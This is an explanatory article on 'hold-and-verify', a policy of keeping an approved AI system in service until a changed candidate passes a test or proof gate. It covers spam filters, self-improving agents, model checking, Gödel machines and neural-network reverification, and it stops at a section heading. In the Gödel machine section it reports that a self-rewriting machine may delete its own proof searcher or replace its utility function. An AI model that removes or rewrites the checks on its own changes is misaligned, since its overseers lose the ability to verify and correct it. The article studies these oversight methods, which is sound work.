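# Keeping a verified AI system in service while its successor is tested

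## The policy and its parts

Hold-and-verify is a policy for changing an AI system that people already rely on. The operator keeps an approved version in service and replaces it with a changed version only after the new one has passed a check. Software firms release new versions of ordinary programs in much the same way, and regulators ask for something similar from the makers of medical devices. AI agents are programs built around a language model that carry out tasks in many steps. The policy has recently been applied to them too, because some agents now generate changes to their own instructions, memory and tools, and somebody has to decide which changes to keep.

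### The loop

The loop starts with an incumbent, the approved version now in service. An engineer or a program makes a change to it, which produces a candidate. The operator then applies the gate, the rule for deciding from proofs or test results whether the candidate replaces the incumbent. Replacing the incumbent with an approved candidate is called promotion. The incumbent keeps running until a candidate passes, and that period is called the hold. The loop starts again with the next change.

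Write V(t) for the version in service after round t, and C(t) for the candidate in that round. The whole policy is then one rule:

V(t) = C(t) if the gate accepts C(t); otherwise V(t) = V(t−1).

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) states the rule in this form for agents that revise their own prompts, memory, tools and workflows. It divides the loop into a solver that does the tasks, a proposer that generates candidates, and the gate. Because V(t−1) appears on the right-hand side of the rule, each decision carries over into the next round. If a bad version passes the gate, it becomes the incumbent, and the operator may judge the next candidate against it. It also affects what the proposer generates later, so two gates that differ on one decision can lead to quite different systems ten rounds later.

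As an example with invented numbers, a mail provider retrains its spam filter every month. Its gate tests each candidate on 10,000 spam messages and 10,000 legitimate ones, all recent and labelled by hand. To pass, a candidate must catch at least 100 more spam messages than the incumbent and misfile at most 10 more legitimate ones. The limit of 10 is a non-inferiority margin, the loss of performance that a gate allows in a candidate relative to a reference version.

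In March the incumbent catches 9,500 spam messages and misfiles 20 legitimate ones. The candidate catches 9,700 but misfiles 60. The gate rejects it because 40 extra misfiled messages exceed the margin, so the old filter stays in service. The engineers find that users had been reporting newsletters as spam, which had trained the new filter to treat unsubscribe links as a sign of spam. They correct the labels, retrain, and in April collect a fresh set of 20,000 messages. The incumbent now catches only 9,380 spam messages, since spammers have changed their wording, and misfiles 21 legitimate ones. The new candidate catches 9,640 and misfiles 24. It passes, and the provider promotes it and stores the old filter in case somebody needs it again.

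It matters that the April messages are fresh. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) requires the operator to freeze a candidate before drawing the sample used to test it. If the engineers use a test result to repair the candidate, that sample no longer counts as fresh for the repaired version. Like the mail provider's gate, Lonkar's requires a candidate to improve by a meaningful amount on at least one main objective and stay within the margin on every ability the operator has chosen to protect. Lonkar adds a set of mandatory checks, for instance on tool permissions or access to data, and a high score elsewhere cannot make up for failing one.

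Lonkar also separates two reasons for not promoting a candidate. The evidence may show that it falls short, or there may be too little evidence to tell. Under the rule above, the incumbent stays in both cases, but an inconclusive candidate may be a good one that needs a larger test. Lonkar allows more sampling only if the operator planned for it beforehand or uses a statistical method that permits repeated looks at the data.

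A candidate that passes the gate need not enter full service at once. In Lonkar's scheme it first runs as a canary, on a small share of the traffic or with restricted permissions, and becomes the persistent version only if it meets criteria the operator set in advance. If it does not, the operator restores the incumbent. Rollback means returning to an earlier version after a promotion has gone wrong. The provider can reinstall the old filter in minutes, but that does not help a customer who has already missed an invoice. Lonkar likewise notes that restoring an agent's configuration does not undo what the agent did in the outside world. A fallback, by contrast, is a trusted system that takes over while the candidate is running, as soon as the candidate misbehaves or leaves its approved limits.

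### What can change after release

The rule applies to versions, so it requires a way to tell where one version ends and the next begins. This is easy with the spam filter, because each month's training run produces a new file of weights (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts). Hold-and-verify fits best when weights are replaced in batches like this, because there is a definite new file to freeze and test, and an old one to keep.

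Weights may also change continuously while the system is at work, as in a spam filter that adjusts itself a little each time a user clicks "not spam". The *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence Glossary* from the FDA, the US regulator of medicines and medical devices, defines a locked model as one that gives the same output each time it receives the same input and does not change with use. A continual learning model has a defined process for changing its behaviour, so the same input may later produce a different output. The FDA's 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, places systems on a spectrum between the two. It splits adaptation into learning, in which the algorithm works out how to change, and updating, in which the new version goes into use. A gate can be placed between these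 stages. A system that learns and updates in the same instant leaves no gap for one, and it is a hard question whether a gap can be restored without giving up the benefit of learning.

The FDA's definition of "locked" fits language models awkwardly. Most of them pick each word partly at random, so the same weights can give different answers to the same question. In a locked language model, the probability of each answer stays constant. Gao and colleagues allow for the variation by treating a system's score as an average over tasks and over the randomness of the run.

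A third kind of change alters the system around the weights but not the weights themselves. Lonkar defines the incumbent as the model, the prompt, the persistent memory, the tools, the logic that coordinates them and the constraints on what the agent may do. A change to any of these can make a new candidate. In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, complained for weeks that its work had got worse. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), the cause was three separate changes to the product around the model. The weights had not changed, so a gate applied only to new weights would have missed all three. One change affected memory. The company meant to clear the model's older reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour, but a bug cleared it at every turn from then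 on (Willison, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, 2026). Another was an instruction to be less wordy, which, combined with other changes to the prompt, made the code worse. Anthropic withdrew it after four days.

Finally, the world may change while the system stays the same. The spam filter did not change between March, when it caught 9,500 messages, and April, when it caught 9,380. This is drift, a change in the inputs or the world that makes earlier test results less informative. In medicine, the FDA's glossary mentions shifts in patient demographics, in disease trends and in how clinics collect data. The draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), adds a case on the border between drift and an update. A device may contain a general-purpose model from another company,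 and its performance may degrade when that company changes the model. The supplier has made an ordinary update, but for the device maker the change resembles drift, because there was no candidate and nobody applied a gate.

### Proof and test

"Verified" can mean two rather different things, depending on whether the gate rests on a proof or on a test.

In computer science, verification means "establishing that the system under construction conforms to the specified requirements", a definition quoted in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024). Formal verification does this with mathematics. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes the usual procedure, which takes three inputs: a model S of the system, a model E of its environment, and a property Φ, a precise statement about behaviour. The verifier, a program, determines whether S satisfies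 Φ in E and returns yes or no. If the answer is no, it typically supplies a counterexample, a run of the system that violates the property. A yes covers every run that the two models allow, including runs that nobody thought of trying. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) gives the example of seL4, a complete operating-system kernel that its developers checked mathematically against a formal specification, which gave a strong guarantee against crashes and unsafe operations.

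Testing starts from a sample. The operator runs the candidate on a number of cases and scores the outputs. The cases must be ones that the developers did not use to train or tune the model, or the score will flatter it. In the notation of Gao and colleagues, u is the score of one output, between 0 and 1, and J is the expected score over all the tasks that the system might meet, drawn from some distribution D. Nobody can observe J directly. What the gate needs to know is the difference

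Δ = J(candidate) − J(incumbent),

and the sample provides an estimate of it. If the margin is ε, a candidate with Δ ≤ −ε is unacceptable, one with Δ between −ε and 0 is slightly worse but tolerable, and one with Δ above 0 is an improvement. "Verified" then means that the sample would have been unlikely to look so good if the candidate were in fact unacceptable, with "unlikely" pinned to a number that the operator chose in advance.

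A proof covers every permitted input, whereas a test measures an average. Suppose the new spam filter misfiles 24 legitimate messages in 10,000, well within the margin, and all 24 come from the same small bank. The filter would be useless to that bank's customers, but the average would barely change. A proof that the filter never misfiles a message from an address in the user's contacts would rule out one failure of this sort for every possible message. It would not show that the filter catches any spam, because a filter that lets everything through also satisfies the property. Proofs tend to be available for narrow properties that can be written in logic, and tests for broad ones that can only be scored, so a sensible gate may well require some of each.

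Seshia and colleagues use the term "formal verification" more loosely, to include simulations that search for violations of a formal property without a guarantee of finding them. A claim that a system "has been verified" therefore means little unless the reader knows the method, the property and the conditions.

The conditions deserve as much attention as the property. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) explains that the specification of the environment is meant to make the assumptions explicit. For a device driver, the environment might be a model of the operating system, and the proof holds for operating systems that behave as the model does. Engineers often deliberately include more behaviour in the environment model than can really occur. A property proved under such a model also holds in the real environment, but the model also produces counterexamples that could never happen. Seshia and colleagues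 expect so many of these for a car in city traffic that verification would become useless. A gate built on such a model would reject good candidates.

Test results also depend on conditions, though these are easier to overlook. A result holds only for the distribution the sample came from and the scoring method used. Lonkar acknowledges that the paper's statistical guarantees do not establish that the evaluator measures the right thing, or that the test cases resemble what the agent will meet in service.

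### What the policy takes for granted

Hold-and-verify protects users only if two assumptions are true. The first is that the incumbent stays acceptable during the hold. Its earlier check does not guarantee this, because the incumbent passed under the conditions at its approval date, and those conditions can drift even if its weights stay the same. The rule V(t) = V(t−1) does not guard against such drift, so a policy that retains the incumbent whenever there is doubt will retain it even if it has become dangerous.

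The second assumption is that the gate can distinguish good candidates from bad ones. A false acceptance occurs when the gate promotes a candidate that is unacceptable by the gate's own standard. For example, a filter that really misfiles 30 more legitimate messages in 10,000 may, by luck, misfile only three more in the test sample. Gao and colleagues describe the simplest gate, which they call greedy. It accepts any candidate that scores higher than the incumbent on a fixed set of test tasks. Some inferior candidates will pass by chance, and reusing the same tasks every round increases the risk because candidates come to fit those tasks in particular. A gate can also reject a real improvement, or miss a fault because its tests do not reproduce the conditions in which the fault appears. Anthropic reports that neither its own use of Claude Code nor its evaluations at first reproduced the problems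 that customers were describing.

The two assumptions are in tension. An operator who worries about false acceptance will ask for more evidence. Gathering it lengthens the hold, and a longer hold relies more on the incumbent remaining acceptable.

The second assumption is easy to justify in one setting, where an agent's behaviour is a plan with a finite number of states, as in *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (Gordon, 2011). A program can then search every state the plan can reach, and the search always ends with a yes or a no. If the model is faithful and the computer is fast enough, such a gate makes no mistakes about the stated property, because it checks every reachable state instead of a sample.

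Learned models are hard to check exhaustively. Even a modest spam filter has too many possible inputs to list, and nobody has a definition of spam in logic against which to check its answers. Seshia and colleagues raise the same difficulty for the part of a self-driving car that distinguishes people from other objects. They suggest specifying the behaviour of the whole car instead, for example that it keeps a minimum distance from any object while it moves. This property can be stated precisely, but verifying it also requires a model of the car's environment, and on a street in rush hour it may be impossible to name all the relevant variables, let alone model them. If the learned model goes on learning, the verification must also cover its future changes or be repeated as they occur. The gate for a learned model must therefore rely on proofs of narrow properties and samples of broad ones,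 and it is an open question how much confidence these can provide before the hold has lasted too long.

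## Agents whose plans can be checked exhaustively

Gordon, whose paper first appeared in 2000, wanted agents that could adapt in the field and still obey fixed rules, such as never deleting a user's file. Her agents follow plans in the form of finite-state automata, which are sets of states with rules for moving between them. In each state the agent may take certain actions, and its action, sometimes together with what it sees other agents do, determines the next state. The plan runs indefinitely. The agent can choose among the permitted actions on any basis, including sensor readings, and a proof about the plan holds whichever it chooses.

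A designer writes the first plan by hand or evolves it in a simulator, and a program verifies it before release. In the field, the agent makes one change to the plan at a time and verifies the plan again after each change. In Gordon's experiments, the changes are random mutations. If the new plan fails, the agent can repair it, or go back to the old plan and try a different change. Going back is a small-scale form of hold-and-verify, with the old plan as the incumbent and the mutated plan as the candidate. Gordon leaves repair methods to later work and focuses mainly on the speed of re-verification, because an agent may have to adapt in an emergency.

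### Searching a three-state plan

Gordon uses an exhaustive search called model checking, which begins at the plan's starting point and looks for a violation of the property.

A hypothetical delivery robot with a lid over its cargo has a plan with three states and four actions. Each cell of the table gives the next state, and a dash means the robot may not take that action in that state.

| State | drive | open | unload | close |
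|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travelling | Travelling | Unloading | – | – |
| Unloading | – | – | Unloading | Ready |
| Ready | Travelling | Unloading | – | – |

The robot starts in Travelling with the lid shut. The property forbids one sequence of actions: "open" followed later by "drive", with no "close" in between. To check it, the program pairs the plan with a second, very small automaton that records whether the lid is open. Three plan states and two lid positions make six pairs, and the search visits those that the robot can reach:

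- From (Travelling, shut), "drive" leads back to the same pair and "open" leads to (Unloading, open).
- From (Unloading, open), "unload" leads back to the same pair and "close" leads to (Ready, shut).
- From (Ready, shut), "drive" leads to (Travelling, shut) and "open" leads to (Unloading, open).

The search stops because it finds no new pairs. The robot can reach three of the six pairs. It can drive in two of them, and the lid is shut in both. The plan therefore satisfies the property on every run, although there are infinitely many.

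Suppose a mutation changes one cell, so that "unload" leads from Unloading to Ready. This saves the robot some time, but the search now reaches (Ready, open) from (Unloading, open), and the robot may drive in Ready. The checker rejects the candidate and returns the counterexample "open, unload, drive". A different mutation to the original plan passes. It makes "close" lead from Unloading straight to Travelling, so the robot can reach only (Travelling, shut) and (Unloading, open), and it cannot drive while unloading.

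Gordon's general-purpose checker works in a similar way. It combines the plan with an automaton that accepts exactly the runs that violate the property, then looks for a loop through a state marked as bad. A plan with finitely many states must eventually loop if it runs for ever, so finding no such loop shows that no run violates the property.

She concentrates on two kinds of property. An invariance property forbids an action, or a combination of actions by several agents, at all times. A response property requires that some response eventually follows every trigger. Her running example has a lander and two rovers on another planet. One rover collects samples and the other carries them to the lander. An invariance property in this example is that the carrier must never deliver while the lander is transmitting to Earth. A response property is that whenever the collecting rover delivers, the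 lander must eventually receive something. The delivery robot's original plan would fail the response property "every 'open' eventually leads to a 'close'", because it lets the robot keep unloading forever.

### Changes that are safe in advance

A learning operator is a type of change to the plan. Gordon proves that some operators preserve certain properties in any plan already verified to have them, so the agent doesn't need to recheck those properties after making such a change.

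Removals are the clearest case. If the agent deletes a transition, or stops allowing one of the actions on it, the plan permits no new sequences of actions. The old sequences all satisfied the property, so the remaining ones do too. This argument works for every property that can be written in temporal logic, the standard notation for statements about order in time. It works for response properties even when the deleted step lies between the trigger and the response. However, a plan that permits no sequences satisfies every property, so Gordon notes that the learner must separately check that the plan is still useful.

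Adding a transition to a plan is not guaranteed to preserve its verified properties, since the new transition may permit what a property forbids. Redirecting an action back to the current state, or along a transition that the plan already had, does not let the agent reach any new state or action. Invariance properties therefore still hold, but response properties may fail because the agent might now loop without ever responding. If the redirected action creates a new transition, it may lead into a part of the plan that no earlier run could reach, so the agent has to check both kinds of property.

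| Change | Invariance, single plan | Response, single plan | Either kind, separate plan for each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a transition or an action | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Redirect an action to the current state or along an existing transition | Safe | Check | Check |
| Redirect an action along a new transition | Check | Check | Check |
| Add a transition or an action | Check | Check | Check |

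These results depend heavily on the kind of property. The delivery robot's time-saving mutation redirected "unload" along the existing transition from Unloading to Ready, a change that preserves every invariance property. It still broke the lid rule, because that rule concerns the order of actions and the mutation allowed the same actions in a new order.

### Several agents at once

When a property concerns what several agents do together, the checker must search their joint states, which are all the combinations of the agents' individual states. If n agents have k states each, there are kⁿ joint states. The lander has three states and the two rovers have two each, so there are only 12 joint states. Three agents with 45 states each have 91,125, and ten such agents would have about 3.4 × 10¹⁶. By the time Gordon wrote, researchers had model-checked a system with 10¹²⁰ states with techniques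 that shrink the search. She cautions that many of these techniques apply only to restricted kinds of system and few are fully automatic.

When each agent keeps and adapts its own plan, removals are the only changes still known in advance to be safe. Suppose the lander changes its plan so that it keeps transmitting in a situation where it used to switch to receiving. This redirection is harmless within the lander's own plan, but the carrier rover still moves on to its delivering state. The rover can then be delivering while the lander is transmitting, which the invariance property forbids.

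### Checking only what changed

Gordon shortens the check for changes that do need one. A change to one cell of a plan can affect only what happens from that cell onwards. Her incremental algorithms therefore restart the search at the joint states that contain the changed state, skipping any that the earlier search never reached, and follow the changed action first. They also update the table of joint states instead of rebuilding it. With three 45-state agents and 12 joint actions, that table has 1,093,500 entries, and a change to one cell of one agent's plan affects at most 2,025 of them.

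She timed the algorithms on randomly generated plans for three agents, averaging over 30 runs. With 45-state plans and invariance properties, the time to update the joint table fell from 0.19 seconds to 0.0006, and the search time from 0.21 seconds to 0.0005. The gain was smaller for response properties, where the search time fell from 0.18 seconds to 0.09. The order of actions matters for these properties, so the program has to revisit states it had already cleared. In the worst case, where almost the whole plan lies downstream of the change, the incremental search can take as long as a full one.

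Gordon's largest speed-up, a factor of about half a billion, comes from an algorithm for one narrow case, in which the agent allows an extra action on an existing transition of a single plan and the property is a response property. Without any search, the algorithm rejects the change if the extra action is a trigger, or if the actions already on the transition counted as a response and the extra one does not. With 45-state plans it took six millionths of a second, against 2,870 seconds for the full check. This comparison overstates the speed-up, because the full check went on to list every violation, an average of 12,553 per run. In the experiments where it found no violations, the full check took 0.18 seconds on plans of the same size.

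The quick test is also overcautious. Half of its predictions on the 45-state plans were false alarms, as were a third on the 25-state plans. Gordon answers that an agent can try many changes with the quick test in the time the full check takes to process one. This is a good answer because the quick test never accepts a plan that violates the property, so it remains reliable however many plans the agent submits. A test on a sample can pass a bad candidate by luck, and this becomes more likely as more bad candidates are submitted.

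Even for finite plans, the method handles only one change at a time. It does not cover random transitions or properties with deadlines, such as a response within ten seconds.

### A program that waits for a proof

A proof can also be the condition for replacing a system when its successor could be any program. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite is worth making.

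The machine starts with an ordinary problem solver, which deals with the outside world, and a proof searcher, which runs alongside it. The searcher works from axioms, statements that it takes as given. They describe the hardware, the initial program, what the designer knows about the environment, and a utility function u, for instance the total reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life. The searcher generates candidate programs together with proofs about them. The machine switches to a candidate only after the searcher has derived a theorem of the form

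u(switch to the candidate at time t) > u(keep the current program at time t).

If the machine keeps its current program, that program can continue searching for something better. A candidate that improves on the present problem solver is therefore rejected if waiting has a higher expected value. Schmidhuber calls an accepted rewrite globally optimal in this sense. He also gives a weaker criterion, with ≥ in place of >, under which the machine adopts any change that provably does not make things worse. This resembles a non-inferiority test with a margin of zero, but uses a proof instead of a sample.

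Some of these proofs should be easy. If a rewrite doubles the speed of a subroutine and takes negligible time to install, the machine can prove it worthwhile without calculating either utility exactly.

The gate is sound relative to its axioms because the machine can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier theorems, or recording what it currently observes in its own memory. Only the routine that recognises the required theorem can trigger the switch, so any rewrite that passes is better if the axioms are true. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, since in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, including that a disastrous rewrite is better. Even with consistent axioms, the machine can validly prove that a harmful change is better if the axioms misdescribe the environment.

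The utility function matters just as much, because the machine can also rewrite the part that checks its rewrites. Schmidhuber notes that in some dull environments, where a Gödel machine gets the most reward by repeating one action as fast as possible, it may delete most of its own software, including the proof searcher. It may also replace its utility function if it can prove that the new one is better by the old one's standard.

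The machine may wait indefinitely for a proof that a rewrite is worthwhile. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system of the usual kind that is rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and the statement that a particular rewrite is worthwhile may be one of them. For some environments and utility functions, no rewrite has the required proof. Even if a proof exists, it may require more memory or time than the machine has. The initial searcher divides its time among proof-generating programs according to probabilities that the designer assigns in advance. If the program that would find the proof has a probability of one in a billion, the search may take about a billion times as long as running that program alone. Schmidhuber's claim that the searcher is optimal ignores such constant factors, although the machine might later prove that a faster searcher is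 worth installing.

Until a Gödel machine proves that a rewrite is useful, its original problem solver stays in service, however poor it is. Schmidhuber is not worried that the machine will miss useful rewrites it cannot prove, because he thinks humans could not do much about them either. This seems too strong, since engineers constantly adopt changes based on tests. The success-story algorithm, which Schmidhuber had worked on earlier, also relied on measured results. It let a learner modify itself and from time to time rolled back the modifications that had not led to faster reward. He considers the Gödel machine much more powerful in theory, but he supports this with theorems, not measurements of a working machine. Later designs, such as that of Gao and colleagues, use statistical evidence instead of proof.

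### Agents that learn what their actions do

Gordon's agents adapt by changing their plans. *Adaptive Cognitive Agents*, by Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues, addresses the case where the world changes and an action no longer has its usual effect. The agents in the paper have explicit beliefs and goals and a library of plans that a programmer wrote in advance. Stringer and colleagues built a prototype in Gwendolen, a programming language whose agents a model checker can verify.

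In one example, a robot patrols four waypoints, numbered 0 to 3. Each action has a description of when the robot can take it and what it should achieve. For the move from 0 to 1, the robot must start at 0 and should end at 1. The agent compares every outcome with the description and keeps a log of recent results. Suppose an obstacle appears between 0 and 1, and the robot ends up at 3 twice. The obstacle then grows, and on the next two attempts the robot stays at 0. When recent failures pass a threshold, the agent writes a new description from the log, giving later failures more weight. Here the four failures have weights of 1 to 4, in order. The two arrivals at 3 score 1 + 2 = 3 and the two failures to leave 0 score 3 + 4 = 7, so the new description records that the move has no effect. A planning program then patches the plan, for example by sending the robot from 0 to 3 and from there to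 1.

If a proof about the plan library assumed that the move from 0 ends at 1, the obstacle makes that assumption false. The incumbent then loses its verification even though nobody has changed it. The log can therefore be used to detect drift, and Gordon's scheme has no way to do this. The patch creates a new candidate. It adds a route that the old plan did not use, and according to Gordon's results, additions need a new check.

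In the cycle Stringer and colleagues describe, the agent patches its plans and then returns to sensing its surroundings. Hold-and-verify would require a gate between those two steps. The hold would be awkward because the incumbent is the plan that has just stopped working. The robot would need something else to do in the meantime, even if only to stand still.

### What a neural network lacks

Model checking needs a finite model that is small enough to search or regular enough to compress. A neural network, like the spam filter, has far too many possible inputs for this. The Gödel machine doesn't need a searchable plan, but its axioms must describe the environment, which is again the problem of describing a street in rush hour.

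Gordon does not specify how the agent chooses among the actions its plan permits, so a network could make that choice, and retraining the network would not invalidate the proof. Other software would have to block every action that the plan does not permit in the current state. The proof would not show that the network chooses well.

The property must also be about things that appear in the model. The delivery robot's table has columns for "drive" and "open", but a network that steers the robot from camera images has only pixels and numbers, and an open lid is as hard to define in those terms as spam is.

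Finally, Gordon can trace the effect of a change. A mutation to one cell matters only downstream of that cell, and a removal can only shrink the set of things the agent might do. In a neural network, a round of training typically changes a large share of the weights at once, and each of them may influence the output for many inputs. Even removing a connection may make the network produce an output that it never produced before. Carrying a proof over from an old network to a new one therefore takes different methods, which must bound how much the outputs can change when the weights change.

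## Proving properties of a neural network again after an update

Most proofs about neural networks concern a property of the form "every input in region A gives an output in region B". In symbols, this is f(A) ⊆ B, where f(A) is the set of outputs that inputs in A can produce. The verifier calculates limits on the output that hold for the whole of A at once, then checks whether those limits lie inside B, so it doesn't need a list of possible inputs.

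One such property is that the mail provider's spam filter never sends a message from a contact to the spam folder. Suppose the filter reads each message as a row of numbers, one of which is 1 if the sender is in the user's contacts and 0 if not. It gives the message a score, and any message scoring above 0.5 goes to that folder. Region A could be every row in which the contacts entry is 1 and the other entries are within their normal ranges, and region B every score up to 0.5. The filter has the property if f(A) lies inside B.

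### Bounding the outputs of a whole region

A network consists of layers of simple units. In the networks that verifiers handle best, each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results, and applies the function ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which turns negative sums into zero. Given the smallest and largest value of each input, a verifier can calculate limits for each unit in the first layer. Those become the input limits for the second layer, and so on to the output. *Verified SHAP* (2026) describes this method, interval bound propagation, as one of the simplest of its kind. Linear bound propagation instead works back from the output to the inputs, and carries two linear functions rather than two numbers.

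The limits from interval arithmetic always contain the true output, but they can be too wide to prove a property that holds. *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (Wei and Liu, 2021) gives a small example, and the network y = ReLU(−2x) + ReLU(x) reproduces its numbers. The input x lies between −5 and 3, and the output must lie between −2 and 12. The first unit ranges from 0 to 10 and the second from 0 to 3, so interval arithmetic puts their sum between 0 and 13, and the proof fails because 13 exceeds 12. But the property holds, because the first unit reaches 10 only at x = −5 and the second reaches 3 only at x = 3, and the true maximum of the sum is 10.

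Splitting the region solves this problem. For x between −5 and −1, the first unit ranges from 2 to 10 and the second is always 0, so the output lies between 2 and 10. For x between −1 and 3, the units range from 0 to 2 and from 0 to 3, so the output lies between 0 and 5. Both output ranges are inside the permitted one, and the two pieces cover every input, so the property holds.

Researchers call this procedure branch and bound. The verifier bounds the output, and if the bound is too loose to prove the property, it splits the problem and tries again on each part. It stops when it has proved the property for every part or found an actual input that violates it. A network that takes images has thousands of inputs, and splitting all their ranges would create too many parts, so verifiers for such networks usually split on units instead. Splitting on a ReLU creates one case where the sum entering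 it is negative, so its output is 0, and another where the sum is zero or more, so its output equals the sum. In either case, the unit no longer loosens the bound.

If the verifier splits every unit, its answer is exact, as in Gordon's search of a finite plan. But n units can produce 2ⁿ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. The problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026, *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*), so nobody expects a method that is fast on all of them. In practice, a verifier that picks its splits well can often finish after checking a tiny fraction of the cases.

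### A proof that covers a range of weights

An update changes the weights, so the simplest way to prepare for one is to treat the weights as ranges, like the inputs. For example, suppose a single unit computes y = ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), both inputs are between 0 and 1, and the property to prove is that y is at most 1. The incumbent has weights (0.6, 0.3). Its largest output is 0.9, when both inputs are 1, so it satisfies the property.

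Now let w₁ be anything from 0.55 to 0.65 and w₂ anything from 0.25 to 0.35. The largest possible output is 0.65 + 0.35 = 1, which is still permitted. This proof covers every candidate in the box, so if an update produces the weights (0.62, 0.33), the gate only has to check that each weight is in its range.

An update to (0.7, 0.2) falls outside the box but still satisfies the property, because its largest output is 0.9, the same as the incumbent's. The gate can't confirm this without a new proof. For weights that aren't negative, the property holds whenever w₁ + w₂ ≤ 1. This condition describes a triangle, and the box is a square inside it with one corner on the edge. A different box, with w₁ from 0 to 0.7 and w₂ from 0 to 0.3, would have covered both the incumbent and this update but missed (0.6, 0.35), which the first box includes. Choosing a box therefore requires guessing which way the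 weights will move.

The boxes also shrink as networks grow. The incumbent has 0.1 to spare, so each of its two weights can move by 0.05. In a unit with 1,000 inputs and the same 0.1 to spare, each weight can move by only 0.0001, because in the worst case they all move in the same direction. In a deep network, later layers may amplify the effect of these changes. An ordinary round of training could easily move the weights by more than 0.0001.

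Wei and Liu use such a margin for networks that adapt in service, such as one that predicts how a particular driver will behave. Their program divides the input region into pieces and looks for a margin δ for the earlier proof. If the weights in each layer have moved by less than δ since the last full calculation, the old result still holds. Otherwise, the program calculates new bounds but reuses those of any unchanged layer. This helps most when engineers fine-tune only the last layer, since the bounds for all the earlier layers stay valid. The program also keeps the old division of the input region while it works well enough.

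Wei and Liu reported speed-ups of up to 100 times in 2021 by skipping the calculation of output limits, which had taken up to 99.4% of the running time in their experiments. A candidate that moves well beyond its margin will gain less. Their scheme requires the system to stop for repair if the property fails, but a hold-and-verify policy could let the incumbent keep running.

### Reusing the earlier case splits

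The incumbent's proof can also help verify a candidate whose weights have changed by more than the margin allows. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, a tool that saves the tree of splits from the incumbent's proof and uses it to start the candidate's.

The worked example for IVAN is a network with two inputs and four ReLU units. The verifier must show that a quantity is never negative, but its first lower bound is −7. It splits the problem on one unit, then on others, until it has five cases that it can prove. This takes nine bound calculations, four that were too loose and five that succeeded. A slight change to the weights alters all nine bounds, but a verifier that starts from scratch makes the same splits and again needs nine calculations. If it starts from the five final cases, it needs only five. IVAN also removes splits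 that barely improved the bound the first time, which leaves three cases and three calculations.

Reusing the case splits from the old proof can't make the new result wrong. The sum entering a unit is either negative or not, whatever the weights are, so the cases still cover every input, and IVAN recalculates each bound with the new weights. A poor choice of cases can slow verification, because the verifier may have to split further. The two networks need the same architecture because the splits refer to particular units.

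By contrast, the method of Elsaleh and colleagues saves facts about the network. When their verifier finds that no violation is possible with, for example, unit 1 inactive and unit 2 active, it records that combination and skips it in later searches. The fact may be false once the weights change, so the method reuses it only for later questions about the same network, with a smaller region of inputs or a narrower set of forbidden outputs. This made verification up to 1.9 times faster. It could still save time at a gate, where checking one candidate may involve many related questions, such as how far an input can vary before the answer changes.

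IVAN's average speed-up was 2.4 times on networks that classify handwritten digits and small colour photographs, and 3.8 times on ACAS Xu, a family of small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The best single result was 43 times. Ugare and colleagues consider updates that leave the new network close to the old one, such as quantisation, which stores each weight with less precision, and fine-tuning to repair errors. The old splits would probably be of little use if the mail provider retrained its filter from random weights every month, but they might help a good deal if each month's training began from the incumbent's weights. Even then, an average gain of 2.4 would cut a ten-hour check to about four hours, which shortens the hold but won't make a much larger network practical to verify.

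### Bounding the difference between two networks

Another approach is to bound how far the candidate's output can be from the incumbent's. In the one-unit example, the update from (0.6, 0.3) to (0.7, 0.2) fell outside the box. Both versions have outputs between 0 and 0.9, so a verifier that analyses them separately can conclude only that they differ by at most 0.9, which is too loose to be useful. If it first subtracts the incumbent's sum inside the unit from the candidate's, it gets 0.1x₁ − 0.1x₂, which is between −0.1 and 0.1. Applying ReLU to both sums can't increase the gap, so the outputs also differ by at most 0.1. The old proof shows that the incumbent never exceeds 0.9, so the candidate never exceeds 1 and passes.

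In a deep network, a differential verifier repeats this step at each layer. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) adds a node for each pair of matching units to hold the difference between them. If the sums entering both units are negative, both outputs are 0, and so is their difference. If both sums are positive, the difference passes through unchanged. Only the other cases need an approximation.

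*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) illustrates the benefit of joint analysis with two runs of the same network on the same input. Separate analyses accumulate errors and so cannot rule out a difference between the outputs, whereas the joint analysis finds a difference of exactly zero. The method builds on work by Teuber and colleagues on proving that two networks are equivalent. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) applies the idea to a network and a version of it with polynomials in place of the usual activation functions. It reports that the difference between two networks is hard to bound tightly with standard verifiers, and that differential verifiers do better when the networks have the same architecture and similar weights.

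A bound on the difference between the candidate and the incumbent is similar to a non-inferiority margin that applies to every input in a region. It suits inputs on which the candidate should behave as before. It can't justify an improvement, because a candidate that corrects the incumbent's mistakes must differ from it somewhere. The mail provider might require a small difference for messages from contacts and test the candidate on everything else.

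### What verifiers could handle in 2026

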